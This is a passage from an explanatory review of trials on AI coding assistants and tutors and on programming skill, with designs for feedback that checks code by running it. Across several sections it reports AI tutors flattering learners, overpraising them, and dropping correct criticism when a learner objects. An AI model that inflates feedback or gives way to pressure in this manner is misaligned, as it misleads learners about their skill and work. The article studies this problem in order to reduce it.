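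Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average assistant user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

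The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. But it did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors. The median was three errors per person, compared with one in the assistant group. One function, for example, had to wait 2.1 seconds and then print a greeting. It is easy to leave out the word `await`:

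```
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)          # should be: await trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

Without `await`, Python sets up the waiting operation but never runs it. The greeting appears at once, along with a warning that something was never awaited. A learner who pastes in correct code never sees the warning, and so misses the chance to learn how the library works by tracking down the cause. The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions, which fits this explanation. But Shen and Tamkin didn't control how many errors people ran into, so they can't be sure that the errors caused the gap.

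The paper is about skills that junior developers need, but most of its participants weren't junior. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only about four had three years' experience or less. People without the assistant did better on average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to tell us much about beginners.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assistant users into six patterns:

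| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
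| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Asking for explanations may let anyone avoid the loss, as the table suggests, but the trial can't show this because it randomized only who got the assistant, not how they used it. People who ask about concepts may be more curious, or may already understand similar libraries. People who are lost may also ask for debugging help repeatedly, then do badly on the quiz because they were already lost, not because of how they used the assistant.

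The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the last three about 33%, so even the better half did only about as well as the average person without an assistant. If the better half were simply more capable, they should be compared with the more capable half of the group without an assistant, which must have averaged more than 67%. The trial is therefore no evidence that the good ways of using the assistant taught people more than working alone.

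The study's setup also encouraged people to let the AI do the work. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat fee, told them to finish as fast as they could, and encouraged the assistant group to use the AI. Someone who needed Trio for their job would have had more reason to read the explanations. But Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that complete whole tasks on their own to reduce learning further, because they leave even less for the person to do.

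People who typed in the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so typing it didn't seem to help. If effort protects learning, it apparently has to go into understanding the code.

### What happened to real beginners?

Studies of beginners started earlier, and their results are less discouraging. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17. Half of them could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into code. Those learners completed more of the writing tasks and did no worse at modifying code by hand. A week later, without Codex, they scored slightly higher than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

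This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that code assistants damage skill. One possible reason for the difference is that the young learners also had to modify code themselves during training, so they couldn't leave all the work to the assistant. This is also the only programming trial here that randomised access and tested people as long as a week later, whereas the Trio quiz came straight after the tasks.

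*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) reports more discouraging results. Nearly all of its 21 students finished writing their program with AI help. Stronger students used the AI to write code they already had in mind and ignored its bad suggestions. Weaker students followed suggestions they couldn't evaluate, and often overestimated how well they had done. Since nobody worked without AI, the study can't show whether AI widened the gap between these two groups or only revealed it.

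A more recent system, LeetCoach, never gives students solutions. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues gave 19 students three problems on the same topic. The students worked on the first alone, the second with LeetCoach and the third alone again, within about 40 minutes. The nine novices passed more tests on the third problem than on the first, and needed fewer attempts. The ten advanced students had less room to improve and gained less.

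These gains don't yet show that LeetCoach works. They weren't statistically significant, and every student used the tool, so there was no comparison group. People usually get better at a kind of problem by their third attempt, and experts hadn't checked that the three problems were equally hard.

LeetCoach's instructions forbid complete solutions but call for an encouraging tone, with "Great question!" as an example. In one sample exchange, a student reports that their code works on one list but fails on [2, 1, -1]. The reply calls this "excellent feedback" and then asks how negative numbers affect the sums. The praise is probably a little excessive, but the hint is right, and the student still has to find the fault. If LeetCoach turns out to build skill, it will have done so while sometimes overpraising students.

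### Better practice, worse exams

The largest trial to find a loss in unaided skill was in school mathematics, so it applies to programming only by analogy. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

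Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results as shares of the available marks. Adding its estimated effects to the average for classes without AI gives:

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
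|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

People usually quote these results as a 48% or 127% improvement in practice and a 17% loss in the exam. The 17% is relative to a low average, and amounts to 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor greatly improved students' scores in practice but had almost no effect in the exam, when they no longer had the tutor. The margin of error for the exam effect runs from about 3 marks worse to 2 marks better.

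Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Students seem to have copied its answers anyway. It raised practice scores by about 36 marks out of 100 on problems it always got right, and lowered them by about 9 on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. GPT Base used GPT-4, and current models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics.

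Did the wrong answers also cause the loss in the exam? The paper's problem-by-problem estimates allow a rough split. With a chatbot that made no mistakes, the estimated loss is 3.5 marks. Reasoning errors, which affected 42% of answers, and arithmetic errors, which affected 8%, add a little more:

3.5 + (0.42 × 2.9) + (0.08 × 9.9) = 5.5 marks

On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the loss would remain if GPT Base were always right. This split is only suggestive, because all three estimates are imprecise (the first has a standard error of 2.7 marks). It is consistent with Bastani and colleagues' preferred explanation, that students used the chatbot as a crutch; their most common message to it was "What is the answer?"

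Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had instructions containing correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. It might have prevented the loss by making students do the work, by not misleading them, or both, and comparing it with GPT Base doesn't show which.

Students who used GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students who used GPT Tutor did about as well as they would have without it, but thought they had done significantly better. Sungu, one of the researchers, said the team had tested one tool with fairly simple prompts, so a better tutor might still produce real gains (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

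### Why do trials in university courses disagree?

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland, covers 2,379 students and 30 instructors in autumn 2025 (it was first released in October 2026 as *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*). The researchers randomly chose which instructors added a study assistant to their course websites. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and drew on the course materials. Within the same course, students in sections with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in sections without it. Their participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also 0.90 standard deviations lower.

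But hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access tried it even once, and about 40% of those had a single session. He argues that such a large effect from so little use isn't believable. A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant harmed only the people who used it, and 15% did, the effect on each user would have to be:

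0.37 / 0.15 = about 2.5 standard deviations

An effect that large would move an average student to below the first percentile. Either access changed something for students who never opened the assistant, or the courses differed in some other way. Final grades also depend on who marks them, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict ones could affect the results considerably. The university's provost said the study had no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the university has held off on a wider release.

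The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. So even if the loss is real, it doesn't show that guided tutoring fails.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study Liu worked on, of an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Middle-school students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. As with the patterns in the Trio trial, this could mean that keener students practised more.

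Two randomised trials found gains on tests taken without AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations in classes whose instructors had designed AI tools for them. The tests were mostly supervised paper exams. The estimate is imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.59.

The other gain is more surprising, because it came from an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates read up on an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without it, and they kept the advantage a week later. The quality of their unaided essays hardly changed. Perhaps a chatbot that explains things is better for learning facts and concepts than for learning to produce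 something, and programming requires both.

UMass Amherst, however, describes an economics course in which exam scores and final grades showed no measurable difference between a section of 29 students encouraged to use AI and a section of 28 barred from using it. The students with AI were more satisfied. A comparison of two groups that size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.5 standard deviations, so a loss as large as the one in mathematics could have gone undetected.

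### Four causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose a learner has written `largest` with `best = 0`, and consults an assistant. The learner could come away no wiser in four ways.

The assistant may supply the answer by rewriting the function with `best = nums[0]`. The learner then has a correct program but might not study it.

The assistant may save the learner effort. This usually happens when it gives the whole answer, but either can happen without the other. The two people in the Trio trial who had the assistant write their code and then asked it how the code worked got the answer and still made an effort. A learner can also skip the effort without getting the whole answer, for instance if the assistant points to the faulty line before they have looked for it.

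The assistant may give wrong advice, such as starting `best` at -1. On [-4, -1] the function then returns -1, which is correct only by luck. On [-4, -2] it also returns -1, which isn't in the list.

Or the assistant may inflate its feedback, leaving the code alone and calling it excellent.

A week later, any of these learners might start `smallest` at 0 as well. The test would record the same failure each time, so a low score after using an assistant can't by itself show which cause was at work. Only the comparison between groups can do that, and most trials changed several things at once:

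| Trial | What differed between the groups | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Answers supplied and effort saved | No significant difference a week later |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answers supplied and effort saved, with explanations on request | About 0.7 SD worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base against no AI | Answers supplied, effort saved and wrong advice | About 0.2 SD worse |
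| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor against GPT Base | Answers withheld and wrong advice reduced | About 0.2 SD better |
| Liu and colleagues | Access to an assistant that few students used | Final grades 0.37 SD lower, including work done with AI available |
| Contractor and Reyes | Access to an ordinary chatbot for study and writing | 0.27 SD better on knowledge tests |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | AI tools designed by instructors | 0.32 SD better |
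| UMass Amherst | AI encouraged or barred | No measurable difference |

The table omits *The Widening Gap* and the study by Tran-Le and colleagues because neither compared groups with different kinds of help. None of the trials in the table was designed to give one group more generous feedback than another. The debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues did vary how much the chatbot agreed with students, but it measured how well they worked while they still had the chatbot.

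Neither a loss nor a gain in one of these trials is therefore evidence of whether flattery does harm. Ordinary chatbots, which tend to flatter, were used in trials that found losses and in one that found a gain. If their flattery were the main influence on learning, the results should be more alike, though the trials also differed in subject, task and length.

### Working code as a false compliment

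When an assistant writes `largest`, "your program works" is true and so isn't inflated feedback, but a learner may still take it as praise for their own skill. The mathematics trial seems to show this effect. Students with GPT Tutor averaged 65% in practice and 32% in the exam, a drop of 33 percentage points. Students with GPT Base dropped by 15 points, and students without AI rose by 4. The GPT Tutor students were also the ones who overestimated how well they had done. Their practice scores were accurate, but measured how well they did with AI help. Bastani and colleagues didn't control the chatbots' tone, so praise in the replies could have caused some of the overestimation.

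This doesn't always happen. In the Trio trial, people with the assistant rated their learning lower than people without it. One wrote that using the assistant had made them lazy, and another saw "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. The participants may have been more realistic because they were experienced programmers. They also gave these ratings after a hard quiz, so anyone who had mistaken the assistant's work for their own would have found out. The Turkish students, however, stayed optimistic even after their exam, so taking a test doesn't always correct overconfidence. Seeing their marks may help learners more.

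People using the Trio assistant never encountered some errors, and stricter comments would not have changed that. A tutor changes the practice itself if it limits its answers or if it chooses each learner's next problem, as the Python tutor described in The Hechinger Report does. But such a tutor could still approve a wrong explanation of why `best` starts at 0.

### How much feedback was there to inflate?

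Inflated feedback can explain a loss only if learners get feedback on their work, and in these trials they seldom asked for it. Shen and Tamkin counted 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code, but only nine (roughly 7% of all messages) about debugging, a category that includes asking whether code is right. The Turkish students mostly wanted the answer. In the Maryland courses, 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

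An assistant can also praise people who haven't asked for its opinion, for example by opening an explanation with a compliment. The researchers didn't report how often that happened or whether the praise was deserved. Praise might also make handing over the work feel more respectable, leading learners to put in less effort. Inflated feedback may therefore explain some of the trials' results, but nothing in the trials shows how much.

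Results could be quite different for a tool whose main job is to comment on learners' code, because any of its replies could be too generous. The closest case in the Trio trial is a group of four participants who kept asking the assistant to debug or check their work, and they had the lowest scores of all. The assistant may have approved code it should have questioned, or it may have just fixed everything for them. One participant asked it to check whether some code looked right and, if so, to move on to the next function. An overgenerous answer would end the learner's work on that code too soon, but Shen and Tamkin didn't check whether the assistant's verdicts were accurate.

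## Which feedback designs develop programming skill?

Choosing each learner's next exercise from their earlier performance has the best evidence so far. In a five-month Python course, it raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.15 standard deviations. Explaining a failed test in plain words seems to help students finish the exercise they are on, but it isn't known whether they can write a similar program later. The evidence for tutors that give hints but withhold solutions is mostly student ratings. Nearly all of these studies provide direct evidence about programming feedback, but none compared inflated with accurate feedback, so any argument that a design also prevents inflation has to be based on how the design works.

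### Run the code before judging it

An AI model that judges `largest` by reading it may miss the bug, or may find it and then retract the criticism when the learner objects. A tool can avoid relying on the model's judgment by running the code. The instructor supplies a reference solution, and the tool runs both programs on the same inputs. If the outputs differ for an input, the learner's program has a fault, and that input demonstrates it. The model writes a comment only after the tool has found a fault, to explain it to the learner.

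The model can also suggest inputs, as long as the tool checks them. Here are three tests that a model might propose for `largest`:

| Proposed test | Learner's program | Reference solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-4, -1] should give -1 | 0 | -1 | Valid, because only the learner's program fails it |
| [-4, -1] should give -4 | 0 | -1 | False positive, because both programs fail it |
| [3, 7, 2] should give 7 | 7 | 7 | No effect, because both programs pass it |

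In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, 66% of the AI-generated test cases were valid, 24% were false positives and 10% had no effect. Running both programs first would have caught the bad test cases before students saw them. In the table's second row, only the expected answer is wrong. A tool that takes its expected answers from the reference solution could keep that input, and the model would only have to generate inputs. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small model, because it was cheap, so current models should make fewer mistakes.

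The instructor's tests decided whether a submission in this course was correct. Each failing submission got an AI hint in words, an AI test case, or no AI feedback. Students who got hints had 2.33 times the odds of eventually solving the problem as students who got no AI feedback. At that ratio, if 80% of students would solve a problem without AI feedback, about 90% would solve it with hints. Students with hints were also about 9% more likely to succeed at any given attempt. The AI test cases made no clear difference to whether students solved the problem, and may have slowed them down slightly.

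Every group saw the instructor's verdict, so the study compares what to add to it. The researchers think that beginners lack the debugging skill to use a failing input and suggest pairing it with an explanation, but they didn't test the combination. They call their results associations rather than effects because only failing submissions triggered AI feedback. Whatever feedback students got, their next submission passed more tests only about a third of the time.

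All of these results measure how students performed with assistance. The course had optional exercises between labs, without AI feedback, which could have shown what students remembered, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

Running the learner's code should make false reassurance rarer. A rule that the model can't report "no issues" while a test is failing would have blocked the seven comments that did so in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*. A learner's objections, however confident or unhappy, also don't change the result of a run. The model could still describe that result vaguely, so it would be safer to show the learner the input and the expected and actual outputs directly. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes a tutor harder to sway.

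The main drawback of testing code against a reference solution is that someone has to write one for every exercise, and a mistake in it affects every learner's feedback on that exercise. The tool should also report "passed 300 tests" rather than "correct".

Tests can't measure whether names are clear or comments are useful. *CodeStylist* (Dickey, Vento and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks style against a course's own rules. Eighteen teaching staff at Purdue University tried it, and on average they judged 60.7% of its output correct and rated the likely benefit to students' learning at 2.61 out of 5. That version used GPT-4o for all the checking. Dickey and colleagues now recommend using ordinary software to check the clear-cut rules and AI to explain the violations. Their advice is sensible, but it is based on expert opinion, since no students took part.

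### How much should feedback reveal?

The structured-feedback trial compared three kinds of AI comment in an online web-development course. For each exercise, the trial randomly assigned students to see one kind of comment, or only the usual error messages, after a wrong submission. The AI had a sample solution but wasn't allowed to show it.

| Kind of comment | What it contained | Time to a correct solution | Submissions needed |
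|---|---|---|---|
| General | Up to three problems, each with a fix and a reason | 11% less | 16% fewer |
| Single-issue | One problem, with a fix and a reason | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Diagnostic | Up to three problems, with their location and impact but no fixes | 18% less | 18% fewer |

These figures compare each kind of comment with no AI feedback and cover only exercises that students solved within 30 minutes. Telling students how to fix a problem didn't clearly help more than telling them what was wrong and where. The number of exercises students eventually solved was high in every group, and the comments didn't change it.

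The single-issue comments were meant to avoid overloading beginners, but students with under three years' experience needed only about 4% fewer submissions with them, compared with about 20% fewer for more experienced students. On newer course material, the diagnostic comments worked best, because the AI could often detect a problem but sometimes suggested fixes for an older version of the technology.

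None of this shows what students could do later. *The Right Kind of Help* (Ghosh, Malva and colleagues, 2025) measured later performance in 398 Estonian pupils aged 9 to 15, who moved a character through mazes by snapping together blocks of code. Each pupil was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group could replace their code with a version closer to the solution, so a few clicks would solve the task. Two other groups got short quizzes, one on the next piece of code and the other on planning. At least a week later, everyone did new tasks without feedback.

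| Group | Practice tasks solved | Later tasks solved | Later tasks with new combinations of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 73.0% | 61.1% | 26.1% |
| Suggested code | 97.2% | 63.3% | 30.8% |
| Quiz on the code | 86.5% | 62.3% | 35.7% |
| Quiz on planning | 86.2% | 62.8% | 36.0% |

A lead of 24 percentage points during practice shrank to two, and none of the later differences was statistically significant. The near-solutions did no measurable harm. The quizzes may have helped with unfamiliar tasks, but confirming this would take a larger study. Pupils who received feedback also reported more skill growth than those who didn't, so even accurate feedback can make learners feel more skilled without a matching gain on an unaided test.

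### Tutors that withhold the solution

Early AI models tended to give complete solutions even when told not to. *CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool designed to prevent this. Students filled in a form with their code, any error message and a question. The tool used one prompt to check whether the question contained enough information and another to request help without example code. It generated two answers and kept the one that better followed the instructions. If that answer still contained code, the tool used a third prompt to rewrite it without the code. The tool ran for 12 weeks in a course with 52 students, who liked its availability and its help with errors. Liffiton and colleagues didn't measure what students learned.

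*CodeAid* (Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach in a C programming course of about 700 students. The tool explained code, marked the lines that needed changing, and gave pseudocode, which describes a program's steps in ordinary language. Of 1,749 sampled answers, 79% were correct. The rate rose from 74% to 87% after a mid-course update that included a newer model, and today's models would presumably do better.

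Students gave the lowest ratings to "Help Fix Code", the feature that most resembles feedback on their own work. It averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for "Explain Code", and only 63% of its sampled answers were correct. Some students also found the answers too brief or wanted example code, which is a drawback when they can easily switch to an unrestricted chatbot.

Feedback that hides the code can still give away the solution. In 53% of sampled cases where students asked for help writing a program, the *CodeAid* tool gave pseudocode for exactly the behaviour they had requested. If the pseudocode for `largest` is "start with the first number, then replace it whenever you meet a bigger one", the learner only has to write it in code.

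Later tools give away solutions less often than one might fear. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of cybersecurity students, 14.5% of 379 sampled conversations ended with the tutor giving a solution. But the evidence that such tools teach anything hasn't improved much. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) relies on student surveys, and reports that some students kept trying to get full solutions. *Towards SocratiCode* (2026) found that a small group of school-age learners preferred gradual hints to immediate answers, but their preference, like the survey responses, doesn't measure learning.

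The best evidence on how withholding solutions affects outcomes still comes from the Turkish mathematics trial. Students with the hint-giving tutor avoided the exam loss but did not do measurably better than students without AI.

A tutor can also withhold a solution without withholding criticism. For example, it can leave out `best = nums[0]` and still state plainly that the function fails on some lists. A designer who tells a model to "guide, don't tell" should check that it still points out faults.

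### Choose the next exercise from performance

A tutor can also adapt what learners practise. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei from January to June 2025. Every student had the same lessons and the same AI tutor, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each problem:

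1. The software began with a guess about the student's starting level, how quickly they learned, and the highest level they could reach in that topic. It based the guess on a survey and on any earlier work in the course.

2. After each problem, an AI model estimated how many serious attempts the student had made, ignoring changes such as extra spaces, and how productive their conversation with the tutor had been.

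3. The software kept many possible descriptions of the student and gave more weight to those that fitted the new evidence.

4. It simulated different sequences of future problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and set the first problem in it. After that problem, it started again from step 2.

At the end, students took a written exam in person without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly large. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the result measures the benefit of personalising the problem sequence, not of having the tutor.

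Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). According to The Hechinger Report, all the students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications. Many were highly motivated and had well-educated parents. The course began with 1,047 students, but the analysis excluded some of them, including those who dropped out. It's unclear whether the method would work as well for reluctant students on a compulsory course.

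The personalised group completed about the same number of problems as the other group but spent much longer on them. The Hechinger Report puts their practice at about an hour per module, roughly twice the other group's time. Chung and colleagues estimate that greater engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain, though they can't rule out other differences between students who practised more and those who practised less. The system took more of the learners' time but didn't require teachers to give more lessons. It also needs many exercises. This one had 40 per module, which an AI model drafted and teaching assistants checked.

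Reports of the trial often mention "six to nine months of additional schooling". That conversion assumes students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations in a school year, a rate that doesn't come from Python courses. Chung told The Hechinger Report that it was "not a perfect estimate".

This design could limit the harm from inflated feedback because it chooses the next exercise based on the learner's attempts, not the praise they receive. A learner who is told that `largest` is brilliant will still get another exercise on starting values if their attempts suggest they need one. But if an AI model overrates a learner's attempts, the next problem will be too hard, so the software's estimates need the same checks as its comments. The Taipei trial didn't vary inflation in either the comments or the estimates.

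### Ask for a prediction before giving the verdict

A tool could ask the learner how likely their program is to work before showing the test results. A learner who is 90% sure of `largest` and then sees it return 0 for [-4, -1] has to revise both the program and their confidence. Based on Kulhavy and Stock's findings, that learner is also likely to study the correction closely. The instructor can also compare predictions with results to track learners' calibration over time.

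No trial seems to have asked beginners to predict whether their own programs work and later tested their unaided skill. In the closest study, *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 82 students received AI-written code for four tasks, with one of eight ways of engaging with it. In "Trace-and-Predict", students stepped through the code and predicted the value of a variable at important lines. In "Lead-and-Reveal", students had to choose what the program should do next before seeing each line. A comparison group got the code and an explanation immediately.

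Students then wrote two similar programs without AI. The comparison group averaged 31.5 on them, Trace-and-Predict 54.1 and Lead-and-Reveal 58.3. The gaps are large, but each group had only 10 or 11 students and no difference was statistically significant. Lead-and-Reveal also took about 50% longer than just reading the code (914 seconds versus 596).

In a second study, with 42 students, Lead-and-Reveal brought students' beliefs about their coding ability closer to their actual ability than Trace-and-Predict or plain AI code did. Choosing the next step may be more like writing a program than predicting values, which mostly tests reading, so students may find out sooner whether they could write the program alone. If so, a tool should ask learners to predict how well their own attempt will do, since they tend to misjudge that ability.

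Asking for self-assessments doesn't always work. *An Integrated Machine Learning and Hierarchical Variance Decomposition Pipeline for Student Performance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which opportunities for self-evaluation improved students' calibration, but general training in monitoring their own understanding didn't always do so. Asking students how confident they are probably doesn't help much unless they can quickly check whether they were right, which they can do by running the code.

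### Make learners slow down after a mistake

A prediction is useless if the learner just types "100" and moves on. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to slow students down on NUMI, a mathematics platform. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used it for one class period and took a four-question test about a week later. The results apply to programming only by analogy.

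Students were randomly assigned to use NUMI with or without its AI tutor. After a mistake, students without the tutor saw a worked solution, while the tutor led the others through the solution step by step, asking questions along the way. When students asked for help getting started, the tutor had them choose between a correct first step and a plausible misconception. The help button then disappeared until they had tried two more questions.

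Separately, students were randomly assigned to either move on freely or first get three answers in a row right. Among students without the AI tutor, this rule led them to attempt nearly five more questions and raised the share who reached three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it didn't improve their scores a week later. If a platform had told everyone who reached three in a row that they had "mastered" the topic, many would have received inflated feedback from a simple counter, even without a flattering AI.

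The AI tutor helped students under the three-in-a-row rule recover from mistakes. Their next attempt after a mistake was right about 40% of the time, compared with 32% without the tutor, though they took nearly three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of them answered the main practised question correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without the tutor, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Slower work also meant that fewer students reached the later material, so a course would have to allow more time or cover less.

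Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest other ways to slow students down, such as asking for a confidence rating before feedback, having students explain their error, or giving a delayed test before declaring mastery. They present these as ideas that still need testing. The delayed test is the most useful here because it would detect inflation from any source, since a program written unaided a week later doesn't depend on the AI's feedback on the first one.

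### Make encouragement specific and true

Research on human praise favours comments about the work over comments about the person. A tool that runs code can also check its compliments the same way it checks its criticisms. For example, it can run a test to confirm "[3, 7, 2] correctly gives 7", and anyone can check "Your loop visits every number" by reading the code. The tool should leave out "You think like a real engineer" because it can't run anything that would confirm it.

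The structured-feedback trial offers a little evidence on tone. It instructed the AI to be kind in single-issue comments and to leave praise out of diagnostic ones. Students solved exercises about equally fast with both. The comments differed in other ways too, so this shows only that a lack of praise didn't noticeably slow students down. The evidence that friendly, accurate feedback keeps beginners going comes from the small studies by Lee and Ko and by Marwan and colleagues, which mainly measured persistence.

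NUMI also shows how a tutor can comfort a learner without changing its verdict. Its software checks each message for signs such as frustration or a demand for the answer. When a student seems frustrated, it gives a supportive reply that leads back to the problem and sometimes offers a way to skip it. Another AI step reviews each draft reply for correctness and usefulness before the student sees it. A programming tutor could use the same step to make sure every reply to a failing program mentions a fault. The NUMI trial didn't test these parts separately. Extra checks can also slow a tutor down, and NUMI lagged under heavy use in the first days of the trial.

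### A better reply to `largest`

Suppose a learner submits `largest` with `best = 0` and a note that 0 means nothing has been found yet. A tool could respond in the following steps, which nobody has tested together.

1. The tool runs the program and a reference solution on 300 lists, some of them all negative. It finds that [-4, -1] gives 0 instead of -1, but doesn't show this yet. It asks, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100, that this works for every non-empty list?" The learner answers 90. The reason for asking is plausible, but no learning outcomes support this exact step.

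2. The tool gives a hint: "Your loop visits every number, and [3, 7, 2] correctly gives 7. Some lists still give the wrong answer. Look at what `best` holds before the loop starts. Which lists could that cause trouble for?" This states that there is a fault and leaves the repair to the learner. Hints like this have evidence from assisted performance, and students tend to like them.

3. If the learner is still stuck, the tool shows the failing input: "Try [-4, -1]. Write down what `best` will be after each number, then run it." The learner sees that `best` stays at 0. The tool then deals with the misconception: "Python treats 0 as an ordinary number. It's bigger than -4 and -1, so neither of them replaces it." The classroom study's authors recommend combining a failing input with an explanation, but that is their judgment and not a result.

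4. The learner changes the first line to `best = -100`. This fixes [-4, -1] without fixing the idea, so the tool runs all the tests again and finds another failure: "That works for [-4, -1]. Now try [-200, -150]. What starting value would work however small the numbers are?" The learner settles on `best = nums[0]`. The tool replies, "All 300 tests pass now, including the all-negative lists. You kept the loop that worked and changed the line that didn't."

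5. A week later, the learner writes a related function without AI, after predicting whether it will pass. Asking for `smallest` would be reasonable, but someone who has only memorised `nums[0]` could get it right. A harder choice is `largest_below(nums, limit)`, which returns the largest number below a limit, for lists that contain at least one. With [9, 2, 5] and a limit of 6, the answer is 5. A learner who starts at `nums[0]` out of habit gets 9, because nothing below the limit can ever replace it.

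6. The result decides the next exercise. A learner who passes moves on to something harder, while one who returns 9 gets another problem about starting values. This is the step with the best support from learning outcomes, although the Taipei software used much more information than one result.

If the learner asks the tool to say that the code is basically right, the tool can answer, "It's right for [3, 7, 2] and wrong for [-4, -1]. Would you like a smaller hint, or would you rather come back to it tomorrow?" The learner gets some sympathy and a chance to take a break, but still knows the code has a bug.
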